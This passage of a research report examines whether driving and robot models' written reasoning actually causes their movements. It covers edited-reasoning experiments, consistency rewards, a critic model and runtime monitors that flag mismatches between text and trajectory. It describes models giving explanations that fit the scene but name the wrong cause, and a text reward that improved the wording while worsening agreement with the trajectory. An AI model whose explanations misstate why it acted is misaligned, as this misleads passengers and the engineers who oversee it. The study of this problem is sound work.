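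Much of the gap between "strong" and "weak" comes from the choice of scale. Nguyen and colleagues divided the average change by how much it varied, which gave a value of about −1 for the sentences about stopping, a large effect by the usual convention. On that scale, a small change scores highly if it happens nearly every time. Manalu and colleagues divided by the effect of blanking the cameras, which makes almost anything look small. They also recorded single plans without letting the car follow them, whereas the simulated car followed its plans and fell 20 metres behind. The two sets of results are compatible, because a change in the meaning of the text shifts each plan modestly, and the shifts add up if the false text persists.

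Chembu and colleagues' finding of no effect is the weakest evidence of the three. It rests on one scene, and they judged the result from plots without giving distances. With the cameras and recent motion hidden, a generator with any access to the text would be expected to respond to it at least a little, and two other studies found that this one does. The software may not have recomputed the stored internal results that the generator works from, in which case the replacement sentence would have had no effect. Nguyen and colleagues describe recomputing these results and confirmed that the stored values were right, but Chembu and colleagues don't describe such a check for Alpamayo. They also found that two-thirds of its trajectories changed under an altered premise, which is hard to reconcile with the text having no effect, although those premises were in the question and many of the questions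 covered a different stretch of time.

A shared test could settle this with fairly little effort. It would use the same real scenes, both empty and busy, and the same sentences about speed and direction, with a paraphrase and the car's own text put back in as controls. It would also need a case where the text is known to have an effect, because putting a model's own text back in gives a perfect result even when the replacement software does nothing. Until someone runs this test, Alpamayo 1.5's sentence probably influences its speed somewhat, but less than the cameras do, and its influence on small sideways movements is unknown.

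### Reasoning that steers can steer wrongly

Alpamayo 1.5's text influenced its driving, so a false statement that the road was clear was enough to cause a collision. Without that influence, it would have stopped for the pedestrian near the kerb. ORION's movements don't depend on the meaning of its text, so an invented car or a wrongly coloured traffic light in its description does less harm, but a passenger also can't learn from the description why it moved.

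Nguyen and colleagues call this a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. The false sentences in their experiments came from researchers, but models also produce their own, such as the imaginary speed bumps. Developers could train models so that their text and movement agree, or use a monitor to check for false statements before they reach the trajectory generator. They could also limit the text's influence, for example by letting it slow the car but never cancel braking triggered by camera input.

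Such a limit would have saved the pedestrian, but it would also make some explanations unfaithful. If the car brakes after the model writes "the road is clear", the passenger can at least see the contradiction and ask about it. The mismatch is harder to notice if the model writes "slowing for the junction" while the limit is applying the brakes because of a pedestrian, since the explanation fits what the car is doing but omits the cause. The vehicle would have to record that the limit had taken effect and base its message to the passenger on that record instead of on the model's sentence.

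## Robots that write their reasoning before they move

Some robot arms and humanoids also run on vision-language-action models that generate text before the robot acts. This text can influence the movement, unlike an explanation generated afterwards from the robot's logs. It usually names a small step, such as picking up a cup, so an onlooker can see whether the robot does it. It is harder to tell whether the robot did it because of the text.

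### From a picture to a motor command

Much of this work builds on embodied chain-of-thought, which Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They started with OpenVLA, a model that turns a camera image and an instruction directly into a movement, and trained it to generate text first. If the instruction is to put a carrot in a red bowl, the model generates the following, in this order:

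1. The task, restated.
2. A plan: move to the carrot, grasp it, move to the bowl, release it.
3. The current subtask, with a reason: the robot is holding the carrot, so it should move to the bowl.
4. A movement phrase, with a reason: the bowl is to the right, so move right.
5. The gripper's position in the image, in pixels.
6. The name of each visible object and the coordinates of a box around it.
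7. Seven numbers for the motors, which set the hand's change of position, its rotation and the gripper.

As in AutoVLA, the text can influence the movement because it comes first in the same sequence. But within the text, the movement phrase "move right" comes before the object coordinates, so the written coordinates can't have caused it.

The training examples came from recordings of people controlling the arm remotely. Software generated each movement phrase from what the arm did over the next four time steps, so these phrases described real movements. The language model Gemini then wrote the plan and the reasons from the instruction, a description of the scene and the movement phrases. The reasons are therefore guesses, made after the movement was known, about why a human operator moved the arm that way, much like the guesses of the annotators who watched dashboard videos.

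In trials on a real arm, the model with reasoning succeeded 66% of the time, against 44% for the same model trained without it. With an unfamiliar camera position, the figures were 64% and 30%. The text also helped to diagnose failures. When the arm reached for a hammer in one trial after being asked for a screwdriver, the text showed that the model had labelled the hammer as a screwdriver. Zawalski and colleagues found that text and movement often agreed, but warn that the model could still write one plan and follow another. The ORION results in driving showed that such agreement can arise even when the meaning of the text has no influence.

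The text may also be out of date. The model generates about 350 tokens per movement instead of 7, so the researchers tried keeping parts of the text fixed for several steps. They also tried having one copy of the model update the plan while another moved the arm. A screen showing the newest plan could then display a sentence that had not yet affected the arm's movement, so an accurate log would have to pair each movement with the text in use at the time.

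### Training on reasoning, then leaving it out

As with driving models, the higher success rates may come from learning to write the reasoning rather than from using it. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) separated the two effects by randomly removing the reasoning from some training examples, so that the finished model could run with or without it.

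This model succeeded in 89.4% of trials on a standard set of 90 simulated tasks when run without text, compared with 90.8% for a model that always wrote its reasoning. Turning the text on in the first model made little difference, so most of the benefit on these tasks came from training. Adding meaningless tokens made the robot slightly worse, so extra computing time does not explain the benefit.

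The text still helped on a real arm with more varied tasks. Without it, the same model more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. Chen and colleagues suspect that the simulated tasks were so repetitive that the model had memorised what the text would contain.

If a robot performs about as well without its written reasoning, its success is not evidence that the reasoning matters. But the text might still affect the robot's movement when it is present, particularly if it is wrong. For example, deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning sentence changed its driving little, but a false sentence changed it a lot.

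The robot is about three times as fast without the text, so a manufacturer might turn the text off in normal use and on only when someone asks for a reason. The robot would then explain its movement after the fact, in a mode that had not produced it. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) describes a later system that can also skip its reasoning. *OneTwoVLA* (2025) instead writes only at certain moments, such as when planning, recovering from an error or dealing with a person, so one piece of text may have to account for many movements.

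### Correcting and corrupting the text

Zawalski and colleagues tested whether better text leads to better movements. On three kinds of difficult task, a person could interrupt the robot arm once per attempt with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning to fit the remark, and the robot kept the new text for five steps. The success rate rose from 32% to 80%. Two models that don't write reasoning benefited less when they received the same kind of correction through their instructions.

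This is good evidence that text can redirect a physical robot. However, the person also supplied information the model lacked, and the researchers did not try a misleading correction for comparison.

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes new reasoning before every ten steps of movement, with both correct and misleading text. They used ten simulated tasks set in the same scene, so the robot could identify the right task only from language. To make a text misleading, they replaced the name of every object in it, turning "turn on the stove" into "turn on the cream cheese box". They counted a success only if the robot completed the original task.

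| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Objects renamed | 76.5% |
| Objects renamed | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects renamed | Correct | 59.3% |

The last two rows are the most informative because the robot received the same wrong instruction in both. Correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 percentage points and improved all ten tasks, so the text must have affected the movements. But it did not control them completely, since success remained 38 points below normal. Before the experiment, Trinh and colleagues had predicted that correct reasoning would bring it to within 5 to 15 points of normal.

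The second row may understate the text's influence. Most of the replacement names referred to objects that were not in the scene, so the robot could not have followed the false text. The researchers watched five attempts at turning on the stove. The robot succeeded in the three where the false text named a missing object. In the other two, the text named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot went for that instead. Five attempts are too few to establish the pattern, but counting how often the robot goes for the wrong object would be an easy way to check it.

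### When the text announces a grasp

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether DeepThinkVLA's stated intentions predict its movements. They searched its reasoning for words about grasping or releasing and measured whether the robot's fingers then closed or opened by more than 2 millimetres. The fingers moved in the stated direction 9.0% of the time and in the opposite direction 14.9% of the time. In the other 76.1% of cases, they didn't move that far.

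The last figure sounds worse than it is. About 81% of the texts mentioned an intention to grasp or release, but a robot moving one object needs to close and open its fingers only once, so even one that followed its plan perfectly would keep them still during most of the approach. It is more troubling that when the fingers did move, only 37.5% of the movements matched the text. After a stated intention to release, the fingers closed nearly three times as often as they opened. Some of these mismatches may not be real, since a keyword search can't easily tell an immediate intention from a later step in the plan.

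Karnik and colleagues also replaced the reasoning in 100 simulated attempts. The robot succeeded 86% of the time with its own text, 89% with corrected text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with none. It also succeeded 91% of the time when they reversed the stated action, for instance from "grasp" to "release". These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The edits changed some gripper commands, but gibberish changed about as many as meaningful edits.

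In a larger test, the researchers steered the model towards more accurate text as it wrote. The share of correct claims about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the success rate over 1,509 attempts stayed at about 78%. The new text turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures. The same method did improve Alpamayo 1.5's driving.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the apparent conflict between the two studies of DeepThinkVLA. The 47.8-point improvement came from tasks where the robot had no other correct source for its goal. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction correct, so the robot could manage without the reasoning text. When Trinh and colleagues also left the instruction correct, renaming objects in the reasoning lowered success by 19.3 points in an earlier run of the ten tasks, but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points in three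 other sets of tasks, where more of the goal can be inferred from the scene.

Changing the object names in the reasoning can redirect this robot, but swapping "grasp" and "release" has no clear effect on its success. A user therefore has more reason to trust the text about which object the robot is going for than about whether it will grasp or release.

### Choosing the movement to fit the words

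Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, start from robots whose plans are right but whose movements are wrong. For example, a robot's text may call for picking up a tin of soup while its arm grasps the cream cheese. Their method makes the robot follow its text in four steps:

1. The model writes what it needs to do next.
2. It generates ten possible sequences of movements.
3. A simulator predicts where each sequence would lead.
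4. GPT-4o compares the predicted final image with the plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

The robot succeeded in 94% to 97% of attempts at familiar tasks. With a new camera position and background, it succeeded in only 45%, still better than the other methods tested.

Wu and colleagues call a robot's reasoning faithful if its movements achieve what the text describes, which doesn't require the text to name the real cause of those movements. Their method makes the text true by choosing actions that fit it. The plan does help cause the robot's actions, because if it had named the butter instead, the checker would have accepted a different sequence. "I picked up the soup because that was the next step in my plan" could then be a faithful explanation. But the check doesn't establish why the model put the soup first, and if the plan is wrong, the robot will carry out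 the wrong plan more reliably.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that a driving model's words must match its actions to be faithful, but that a match alone isn't enough.

Wu and colleagues tested their method only in simulation, where copies of the simulator could predict each outcome very accurately. A physical robot would need a learned model or a detailed digital replica of its surroundings, and a wrong prediction from either could make the checker approve a movement that doesn't fit the plan.

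### Visible reasoning in Gemini Robotics

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a pair of models that can control two-armed robots and a humanoid called Apollo. One model talks to the user and plans the task, and the other moves the robot. The second model can generate "thinking traces", which might give the next step as picking up a tennis ball with the left hand and then describe how the arm will move. It adds these traces to its input before acting, so they can influence the movement.

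Google DeepMind (2025) wrote in its public announcement that the model can explain its thinking, "making its decisions more transparent". The technical report adds that people can use the traces to inspect the robot's plans and predict its next steps, and that this improves trust and safety. The report describes the evidence for these benefits as qualitative.

In the report's measurements, robots got noticeably further through multi-step tasks with thinking turned on. This comparison tests whether the reasoning is useful, but not whether it is faithful, because it removes the text rather than changing the actions it describes. A more direct test of faithfulness would be to change "left hand" to "right hand" in a trace and see which arm moves. Many of the traces also describe the robot's next action without giving a reason, so even an accurate trace may not answer a user who asks why.

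Google DeepMind's newer planning model may have less time to write out its reasoning. Hansen and Xu (2026) stress in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that robots have to think fast enough to keep up with the physical world.

### Easier to check than driving, but less tested

Robot arms should be easier to test than cars. The fastest version of embodied chain-of-thought that Chen and colleagues report, among those that write out their full reasoning, chooses a movement about once a second. An arm at a table can often wait that long, unlike a car in traffic. Many robot subtasks also have a visible result, such as an open drawer, and a sensor can measure whether the robot's fingers have closed. Bends in the road complicate such checks in driving, as Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) point out in *Drive the Thoughts*.

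Even so, researchers have published fewer interventions on the reasoning of robots than on the reasoning of driving models. The two most detailed studies both used DeepThinkVLA in simulation. The evidence from physical robots comes mainly from Zawalski and colleagues, who corrected the reasoning, and from Chen and colleagues and Google DeepMind, who compared robots with and without the reasoning text. None of these studies edited the reasoning of a humanoid or a mobile robot.

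Results from one model may not apply to another. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment on a different model, GraspVLA, in which the reasoning and the instruction specified different tasks. The robot completed the task in its reasoning 94.2% of the time and never completed the one in its instruction. The DeepThinkVLA results are also less certain because neither study included a paraphrase control.

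## Training and monitoring models so that words and actions agree

A vehicle's text and movement are consistent if the vehicle does what the text describes. Consistency is easier to measure than faithfulness because software can compare a sentence with a trajectory without rerunning the model. But ORION's text usually agreed with its movements even though the meaning of the words didn't influence the movements, so a method that improves consistency may not produce faithful reasons.

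### Rewarding agreement in Alpamayo

NVIDIA's training method, described in *Alpamayo-R1*, starts by restricting the sentences the model learns from. Annotators had to choose the driver's decision from a fixed list, with options such as yielding or changing lanes. This ruled out the vague advice to be careful that was common in older datasets. Annotators also had to prefer the most immediate cause of the decision. If the driver was waiting in a queue at a red light, the cause was the stopped car ahead, not the light. GPT-5 labelled most of the 700,000 clips using a similar procedure.

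A model that imitates these examples learns to write a likely reason for a human driver's action and to reproduce the driver's trajectory, but it can learn the two separately. In one case, the model wrote that the car should stop at a stop sign and then drive on, but the trajectory it produced stopped halfway and never resumed.

NVIDIA therefore added reinforcement learning. A second model grades each sentence from 0 to 5 against the label. Rules also convert the trajectory into simple movements, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compare them with the behaviour the sentence describes. The reward for agreement is 1 if speed and direction both match and 0 otherwise. The table shows the results for a small version of the model.

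| Training | Sentence grade (0–5) | Agreement | ADE from human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| Plus reward for the sentence | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| Plus rewards for the sentence and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| Plus rewards for the sentence, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

Rewarding the model only for its text improved the text but made it match the trajectory less closely. As in Google's training accident, the reward changed what the model wrote without improving its behaviour to match.

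The agreement reward fixed this, but a model can earn that reward in two ways. It can learn to make its trajectory follow the text, or it can learn to write text that predicts a trajectory the images have already determined. The text is a cause of the trajectory only in the first case. Alpamayo 1.5's response to edited sentences suggests that its trajectory does follow the text to some extent, although the training may not be the reason.

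Even then, the rules check only the manoeuvre, so "slow down for the pedestrian" and "slow down for the red light" earn the same reward for agreement. The grader does score the reason, but it does so by comparing the sentence with a label about a human driver. If the human braked for a pedestrian and the model brakes in the same place because of a shadow, the model gets the best grade by naming the pedestrian.

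### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

Foutter and colleagues distinguish faithful reasoning from useful reasoning, which improves the driving. In their example, a fallen tree blocks the lane, and the stated reasons for changing lanes are that the next lane is clear and the line between the lanes is dashed. If that reasoning is faithful, the car should stay in its lane once the tree is gone.

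To check whether better driving comes with better text, an annotator compared the sentences an Alpamayo model wrote for 200 samples before and after reinforcement learning, judging whether they differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The model's sideways accuracy improved most reliably when its text had also improved, but it often improved when neither text fitted the scene, and sometimes when the earlier text was better. When the two texts were of similar quality, accuracy along the road improved about as much whether or not they fitted the scene.

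Foutter and colleagues call the link inconclusive, which seems right. A model can also drive more precisely without having a new reason to report. If it learns to brake more smoothly for a red light, its old explanation about the red light is still correct. So the comparison shows that good driving is poor evidence of good text, but it doesn't show that the text is unfaithful.

### Five checks along a chain

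The planner that Foutter and colleagues trained generates a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂), a decision such as "yield, keep lane" (z₃), and finally a trajectory (a). With o standing for what the car observes, the chain is

o → z₁ → z₂ → z₃ → a

In the strictest sense, a planner is faithful if each step depends only on the step before it. If "keep lane" were replaced with "turn right", the planner would have to produce a right turn and could not use the camera images to recover the original path. A real car could hardly meet this standard, because the words "turn right" don't give the position of the kerb, which the planner has to get from the images.

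Because they consider such replacements impractical as a training signal, they use five yes-or-no checks on what the planner has already generated:

- The description fits the camera image.
- The justification follows from the description.
- The decision follows from the justification.
- The trajectory carries out the decision.
- The trajectory also fits the justification.

Comparing the trajectory with both the decision and the justification catches mismatches that comparing it with the decision alone would miss. For example, if the decision is only "yield" and the justification calls for slowing gently, an emergency stop fits the decision but not the justification.

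Each check R scores 1 or 0, and the overall score is their product:

F = R(o, z₁) × R(z₁, z₂) × R(z₂, z₃) × R(z₃, a) × R(z₂, a)

F is zero if any check fails. Foutter and colleagues give a short proof that F is always 1 if a planner is strictly faithful and the checks never err. They reason that a step derived only from the previous one must be consistent with it, and that this consistency extends to steps further apart in the chain. If the checks never err, a single failure would therefore prove that the planner is not strictly faithful.

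The proof assumes that the planner never misreads an image or draws a bad inference. If Alpamayo 1.5 stood still in the simulator only because its text mentioned speed bumps that didn't exist, its explanation was faithful but inaccurate. F would still be 0, as it would be for an unfaithful explanation, because the description wouldn't match the image.

### Passing every check for the wrong reason

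The converse fails too, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the taxi that braked for a radar reflection had generated the following text:

- **Description:** A man is standing on the kerb.
- **Justification:** The car should slow down in case he steps out.
- **Decision:** Yield, keep lane.

The taxi then brakes in its lane. The man is there, the justification follows from his presence, the decision follows from the justification, and the trajectory fits both the justification and the decision. All five checks pass and F is 1, even though the taxi would have braked without the man, because the radar signal reached the brakes without passing through the text.

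More careful checking of the same output would not reveal this. It would take a second run with the man removed.

### Using the checks as a reward

To train with these checks, Foutter and colleagues needed software that could apply them quickly. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro label 40,000 examples, half of which they had deliberately corrupted. On 100 examples that four people also labelled, Gemini's labels matched the majority's 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check. They then trained a smaller critic model, Pinocchio, to estimate the probability c that each pair is consistent. Its balanced accuracy was 87%.

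The planner's reward combines the accuracy of its trajectory with the sum of ln c over the five checks. If c is 0.9 for every check, the sum is −0.53. If c falls to 0.1 for one check, the sum drops to −2.72, so one clear contradiction lowers the reward far more than slight doubt about all five.

They trained on American drives and tested on about 20,000 German scenes.

| What the training rewarded | Passed all five checks | ADE from human driver |
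|---|---|---|
| Nothing (imitation only) | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Accurate trajectories | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Reasoning that matches a reference, much as in Alpamayo's training | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| The critic's checks and accurate trajectories | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

The critic's planner had a pass rate 4 percentage points higher than the Alpamayo-style planner and 18 points higher than the trajectory-only planner, but its driving was slightly less accurate. Gemini both labelled the critic's training examples and judged the test, so some of the gain may come from learning Gemini's particular errors.

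Training that rewarded only the trajectory still raised the pass rate from 27.7% to 43.4%. This shows that the score is only loosely tied to faithfulness, because trajectories that are correct more often will match sensible text more often, regardless of how the trajectory or the text was produced.

Foutter and colleagues came closer to testing faithfulness when they had Gemini add a hazard to 66 German images, such as a fire, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a falling cyclist. In 7.6% of scenes, the critic's planner responded to the hazard in both its text and its trajectory, and the two agreed. The figure for Alpamayo 1.5 was 4.6%. The paper's abstract reports this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about five scenes against three, which could easily be chance.

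The critic's planner changed its trajectory appropriately in 31.8% of scenes (21), but its text reflected the hazard in only 18.2% (12). So in at least nine scenes, even after training for consistency, the planner changed the car's path in response to the hazard but its text did not reflect it.

### Comparing text and trajectory on the road

Mismatches that remain after training could still trigger an alarm while the car is driving. Yu and colleagues treat each sentence as a specification for the trajectory, so a sentence about changing lanes requires a trajectory that changes lanes. They collected 150 pairs of sentences and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator that reconstructs real drives.

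Of the 150 sentences, 50 were unusable as specifications, and 43 of those made claims that the images didn't support, such as placing a vehicle from the next lane directly ahead. Only 16 of the 42 sentences that involved lane changes were usable. In 26 of the 100 pairs with usable sentences, the trajectory didn't do what the sentence described.

Yu and colleagues compared three ways of finding those 26. The first uses fixed rules to match phrases to movements. The second gives a language model the sentence and the planned positions and speeds, and raises an alarm if the model scores the match at 1 or 2 out of 5. The third and most elaborate also gives the model the car's distance from the centre of its lane, calculated from a detailed map.

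| Monitor | Mismatches found (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, positions and speeds | 18 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with lane data | 21 | 4 |
| Jev 1.14, with lane data | 23 | 22 |

The lane data helped mainly on bends. In one case the sentence called for a nudge to the left around a bin, but the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading. The road curved right, and within its lane the car moved left, from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of it. This supports the suspicion that the scoring method produced many of the left-right contradictions that Manalu and colleagues counted for Alpamayo.

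The poor result for fixed rules also casts some doubt on NVIDIA's agreement scores, because Yu and colleagues built those rules to imitate the ones used in Alpamayo's training. If NVIDIA's rules make similar mistakes, the training rewarded some mismatches and penalised some matches. But the imitation may be less accurate than the original. Alpamayo 1.5 may also have learned to satisfy the original rules, leaving mainly the mismatches that such rules miss.

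Speed is a problem for the monitors that use language models. Alpamayo produces a new plan every tenth of a second. Jev, which outputs probabilities instead of text, took about that long, but it raised many false alarms. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was more accurate but typically took 3.75 seconds, in which a car at 40 km/h covers about 42 metres. Waiting for two alarms in a row raised the share of another model's alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches that model caught from 88% to 60%.

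The alarms could still be useful for safety. Seven of the 26 mismatched trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. However, one person labelled most of the pairs. The monitors were also tested only on sentences that people had already judged reliable, so a real car would need a way to reject unreliable ones.

An alarm from the monitor is stronger evidence about faithfulness than the absence of one. An explanation of a movement that the car isn't making can't be faithful, but the monitor would accept an explanation that names the right manoeuvre and gives the wrong reason for it.

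### When fog changes the explanation

A monitor could instead watch for changes in the text a model generates. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) ran Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded scenes and repeated each run with eight disturbances to the images, including noise, fog and darkness. The text changed in about a third of the comparisons. When it changed, the trajectory moved by 21.82 metres on average, compared with 4.13 metres when the text was identical.

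These distances appear to be larger than the average shift of the car's planned positions. The study defines them as the norm of the difference between two trajectories of 64 points, which would be

D = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²)

If every point moved by one metre, D would be 8 metres. On this reading, a D of 21.82 corresponds to a typical shift of about 2.7 metres per point, and 4.13 to about half a metre. The ratio between the two values is still 5.3. The average distance from the human driver's path rose by at most 0.30 metres under any disturbance, so many of the changed trajectories were probably about as good as the originals.

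The ratio doesn't show that the changed text affected the car's trajectory, because fog alters the images that feed into both. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe the link as correlational.

Random numbers may also account for part of the gap. Alpamayo uses them to choose words and to start its trajectory. The researchers reset the random seed before each run, but if both steps draw from the same sequence, a sentence of a different length would change the numbers that start the trajectory. Rerunning the undisturbed scenes with other seeds would show how much this matters.

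In the same study, the text stayed exactly the same in 35% of the cases where the trajectory shifted by more than 5 metres on the study's measure. Under the heaviest noise, trajectories moved by 8.6 metres on average even when the text was unchanged. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) cites a more direct demonstration by Feng and colleagues, in which small changes to the images altered Alpamayo-R1's actions, sometimes enough to cause a collision, while its stated reasons stayed the same.

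The findings are compatible, because the images can also affect the trajectory without affecting the text. A sudden change in the text is therefore a useful warning, but unchanged text is only weak evidence that the trajectory is unaffected. A car on a foggy road also has no clear version of the same images to compare against. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing the car's successive sentences instead, but they have not yet tested this.

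### Letting checked facts reject a path

Jain and colleagues gave the text a defined role in choosing the path. They left an existing planner, Drive-JEPA, unchanged. It proposes 32 paths and normally picks the one it scores highest. A separate vision-language model fills in a sheet of facts, such as the colour of the traffic light, the distance to the stop line, the positions of other road users and the length of free road ahead.

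Software then removes any path that conflicts with the sheet, such as one that crosses the stop line when the sheet lists a red light, or one that passes within half a metre of a listed road user. The car takes the remaining path that the planner ranks highest. If no paths remain, it takes the planner's original choice.

Whenever the filter changes the path, the software records the path the car would otherwise have taken and the fact that ruled it out. "The car didn't drive on because the light was listed as red" is then a faithful explanation, because without that fact the car would have driven on. If a path conflicts with two facts, either would have been enough to reject it, so the explanation should name both. The record doesn't show why the planner chose its new path over the other remaining paths.

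These explanations are often inaccurate. On a benchmark of difficult scenes, the filter changed the path in 1,221 frames, but the simulator confirmed the problem named in the record in only 40% of them. The vision-language model also missed about a third of red lights in real images. Even when the record is wrong, an engineer could use it to find out which false fact changed the path.

It is less clear whether true facts improve the driving. The filter raised the planner's score from 41.2 to 43.6 out of 100. To test whether the facts were responsible, Jain and colleagues ran a control that switched to the planner's next-best path in the same frames without using facts. The filter scored 2.0 points higher than the control, but the 95% interval ran from −0.1 to 4.2, so the difference may be due to chance. When the filter used exact facts from maps and annotations, it beat a corresponding control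 by 3.6 points, and the interval excluded zero.

Jain and colleagues also tried feeding the facts to a neural network that re-scored the 32 paths. Removing the facts changed the network's choice in more than a third of frames, so they influenced it, but nothing showed which fact had mattered in a given frame. The network scored 35.5 with the facts and 36.7 without them. Jain and colleagues describe it as a weak baseline, and a better one might use the facts more effectively.

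The filter left the path unchanged in about four-fifths of the difficult frames. In those frames, the planner's own scores determined the path, so a message taken from the fact sheet could still give the wrong cause.

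## How passengers respond to accurate and inaccurate explanations

Passengers can check an explanation against what they see through the windscreen but not against the planner's log. They will notice if the message mentions a cyclist on an empty street, but not if the taxi brakes for a radar reflection and shows "Yielding to pedestrian" when a pedestrian is in view. Experiments have mainly tested errors that passengers can see.

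### Errors in plain view

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (*What Did My Car Say?*, 2025) showed 232 people short videos of simulated drives. The car's explanations appeared on the dashboard, and a synthetic voice read them out. Each person watched nine scenes in three versions, and the driving was faultless and identical in all three. In a scene where the car braked for a pedestrian, the accurate message was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version kept the action but changed the pedestrian to a cyclist. The third also got the action wrong: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

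| Outcome | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

Satisfaction and confidence fell further when the wrongly announced action would have caused a crash if the car had really done it.

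The result in the third row surprised the researchers because the driving never changed. Whether the viewers reacted reasonably depends on how the car generates its explanations. If the explanation uses the same perception software as the planner, calling a pedestrian a cyclist is evidence that the car misidentifies people, and viewers should lose confidence in it. If a separate language model wrote the explanation, the mistake may have nothing to do with the driving. Passengers rarely know which kind of system their car uses.

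The researchers wrote the messages themselves and counted a message as accurate if it fitted the visible scene. By that standard, if a car braked because it mistook a pedestrian for a cyclist, a faithful explanation would count as inaccurate. "Yielding to pedestrian" would be accurate even for the taxi with the radar fault. So the experiment measures how people respond to visible errors, but it can't show whether they notice a false cause that fits the scene. Kaufman and colleagues cite a less encouraging study by Cabitza and colleagues, in which non-experts tended to believe a system even when its explanations were wrong.

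### Vague wording and a faulty detector

A more specific explanation gives a passenger more chances to catch a mistake. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, gave 39 people three rides of about four minutes each in a virtual-reality simulator, with spoken explanations. On one ride, the explanations were too vague to reveal any detection error. They used "traffic sign" for every traffic light, "road users" for pedestrians, and "vehicle" for anything else that moved.

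The other two rides had specific explanations. On one, a single explanation out of 22 was wrong, calling a car a van. On the other, 12 out of 24 were wrong. At a green light, for instance, the car said it was moving because the light was switched off. The researchers had introduced these errors deliberately, and none affected the driving.

| Average rating (1–7) | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
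|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Urge to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

Omeiza and colleagues had expected people to feel safest with the vague explanations. They felt no safer than with specific explanations that were nearly always right. But the vague ride caused significantly less anxiety than the ride where half the explanations were wrong. (The gap in perceived safety between those two rides was not significant.)

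If a company chose its wording by how anxious riders felt, it would therefore have little reason to be vague when its detector was accurate and the strongest reason when the detector made the most mistakes. One participant even took the vague messages as a sign of competence: "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings". The messages never contradicted what riders saw, because they gave so little detail.

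### Why people like to hear a purpose

Several of the researchers behind CEMA, the program that explains a planner by simulating alternatives, have also studied how people explain driving to each other. For *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) made 14 animated clips of traffic seen from above. In one, a blue car brakes sharply when a ball rolls into the road. Each of 54 people watched seven clips and answered four questions about each: what the blue car did, how that helped it reach its goal, what in the scene influenced it, and what change would have made it act differently. Another 382 people then rated the 986 explanations given in answer to the last three questions.

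Explanations of the car's goal and explanations of what influenced it scored about equally, and both scored slightly higher than counterfactual ones. Whichever question the writer had answered, raters gave higher marks for quality and trust when they thought the explanation addressed the car's goals, desires or intentions. This predicted the marks better than any other feature the researchers measured. Whether the writer believed the blue car was self-driving made no difference. Even among the plain descriptions, 38% contained words of purpose such as "wait to" or "in order to".

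Gyevnar and colleagues attribute this to people's habit of treating complicated things as agents with aims. Knowing an aim is also useful because it often stays the same when circumstances change. For example, a driver going home still intends to get there if the usual road is closed. However, the same people judged both purpose and quality, so an explanation they simply liked may have scored well on both.

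The people who wrote these explanations had seen only an animation, so the most popular explanations were onlookers' guesses. A company that tuned its messages to such ratings would tend to favour explanations that cite a purpose, whether or not its planner had one. CEMA's example planner weighs journey time, so "to decrease the time to reach the goal" can be a faithful explanation of a lane change. The planner in the CW-Net experiments instead scored paths by how closely they resembled human driving, so "to keep the pedestrian safe" would please its passengers but would not describe anything it computed. Gyevnar and colleagues add that a company could use the language of intention after a crash to draw attention away from the car's designers.

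The low ratings for counterfactual explanations support the same conclusion. An engineer can test a statement such as "If there were no pedestrians, the car would not have stopped." In earlier studies of simpler settings, such as a program that assesses whether a drinker is over the legal limit for driving, people preferred counterfactual explanations and predicted the program's decisions better after reading them. Gyevnar and colleagues leave open whether explanations that cite a purpose help people predict what a car will do.

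### Before the manoeuvre or after it

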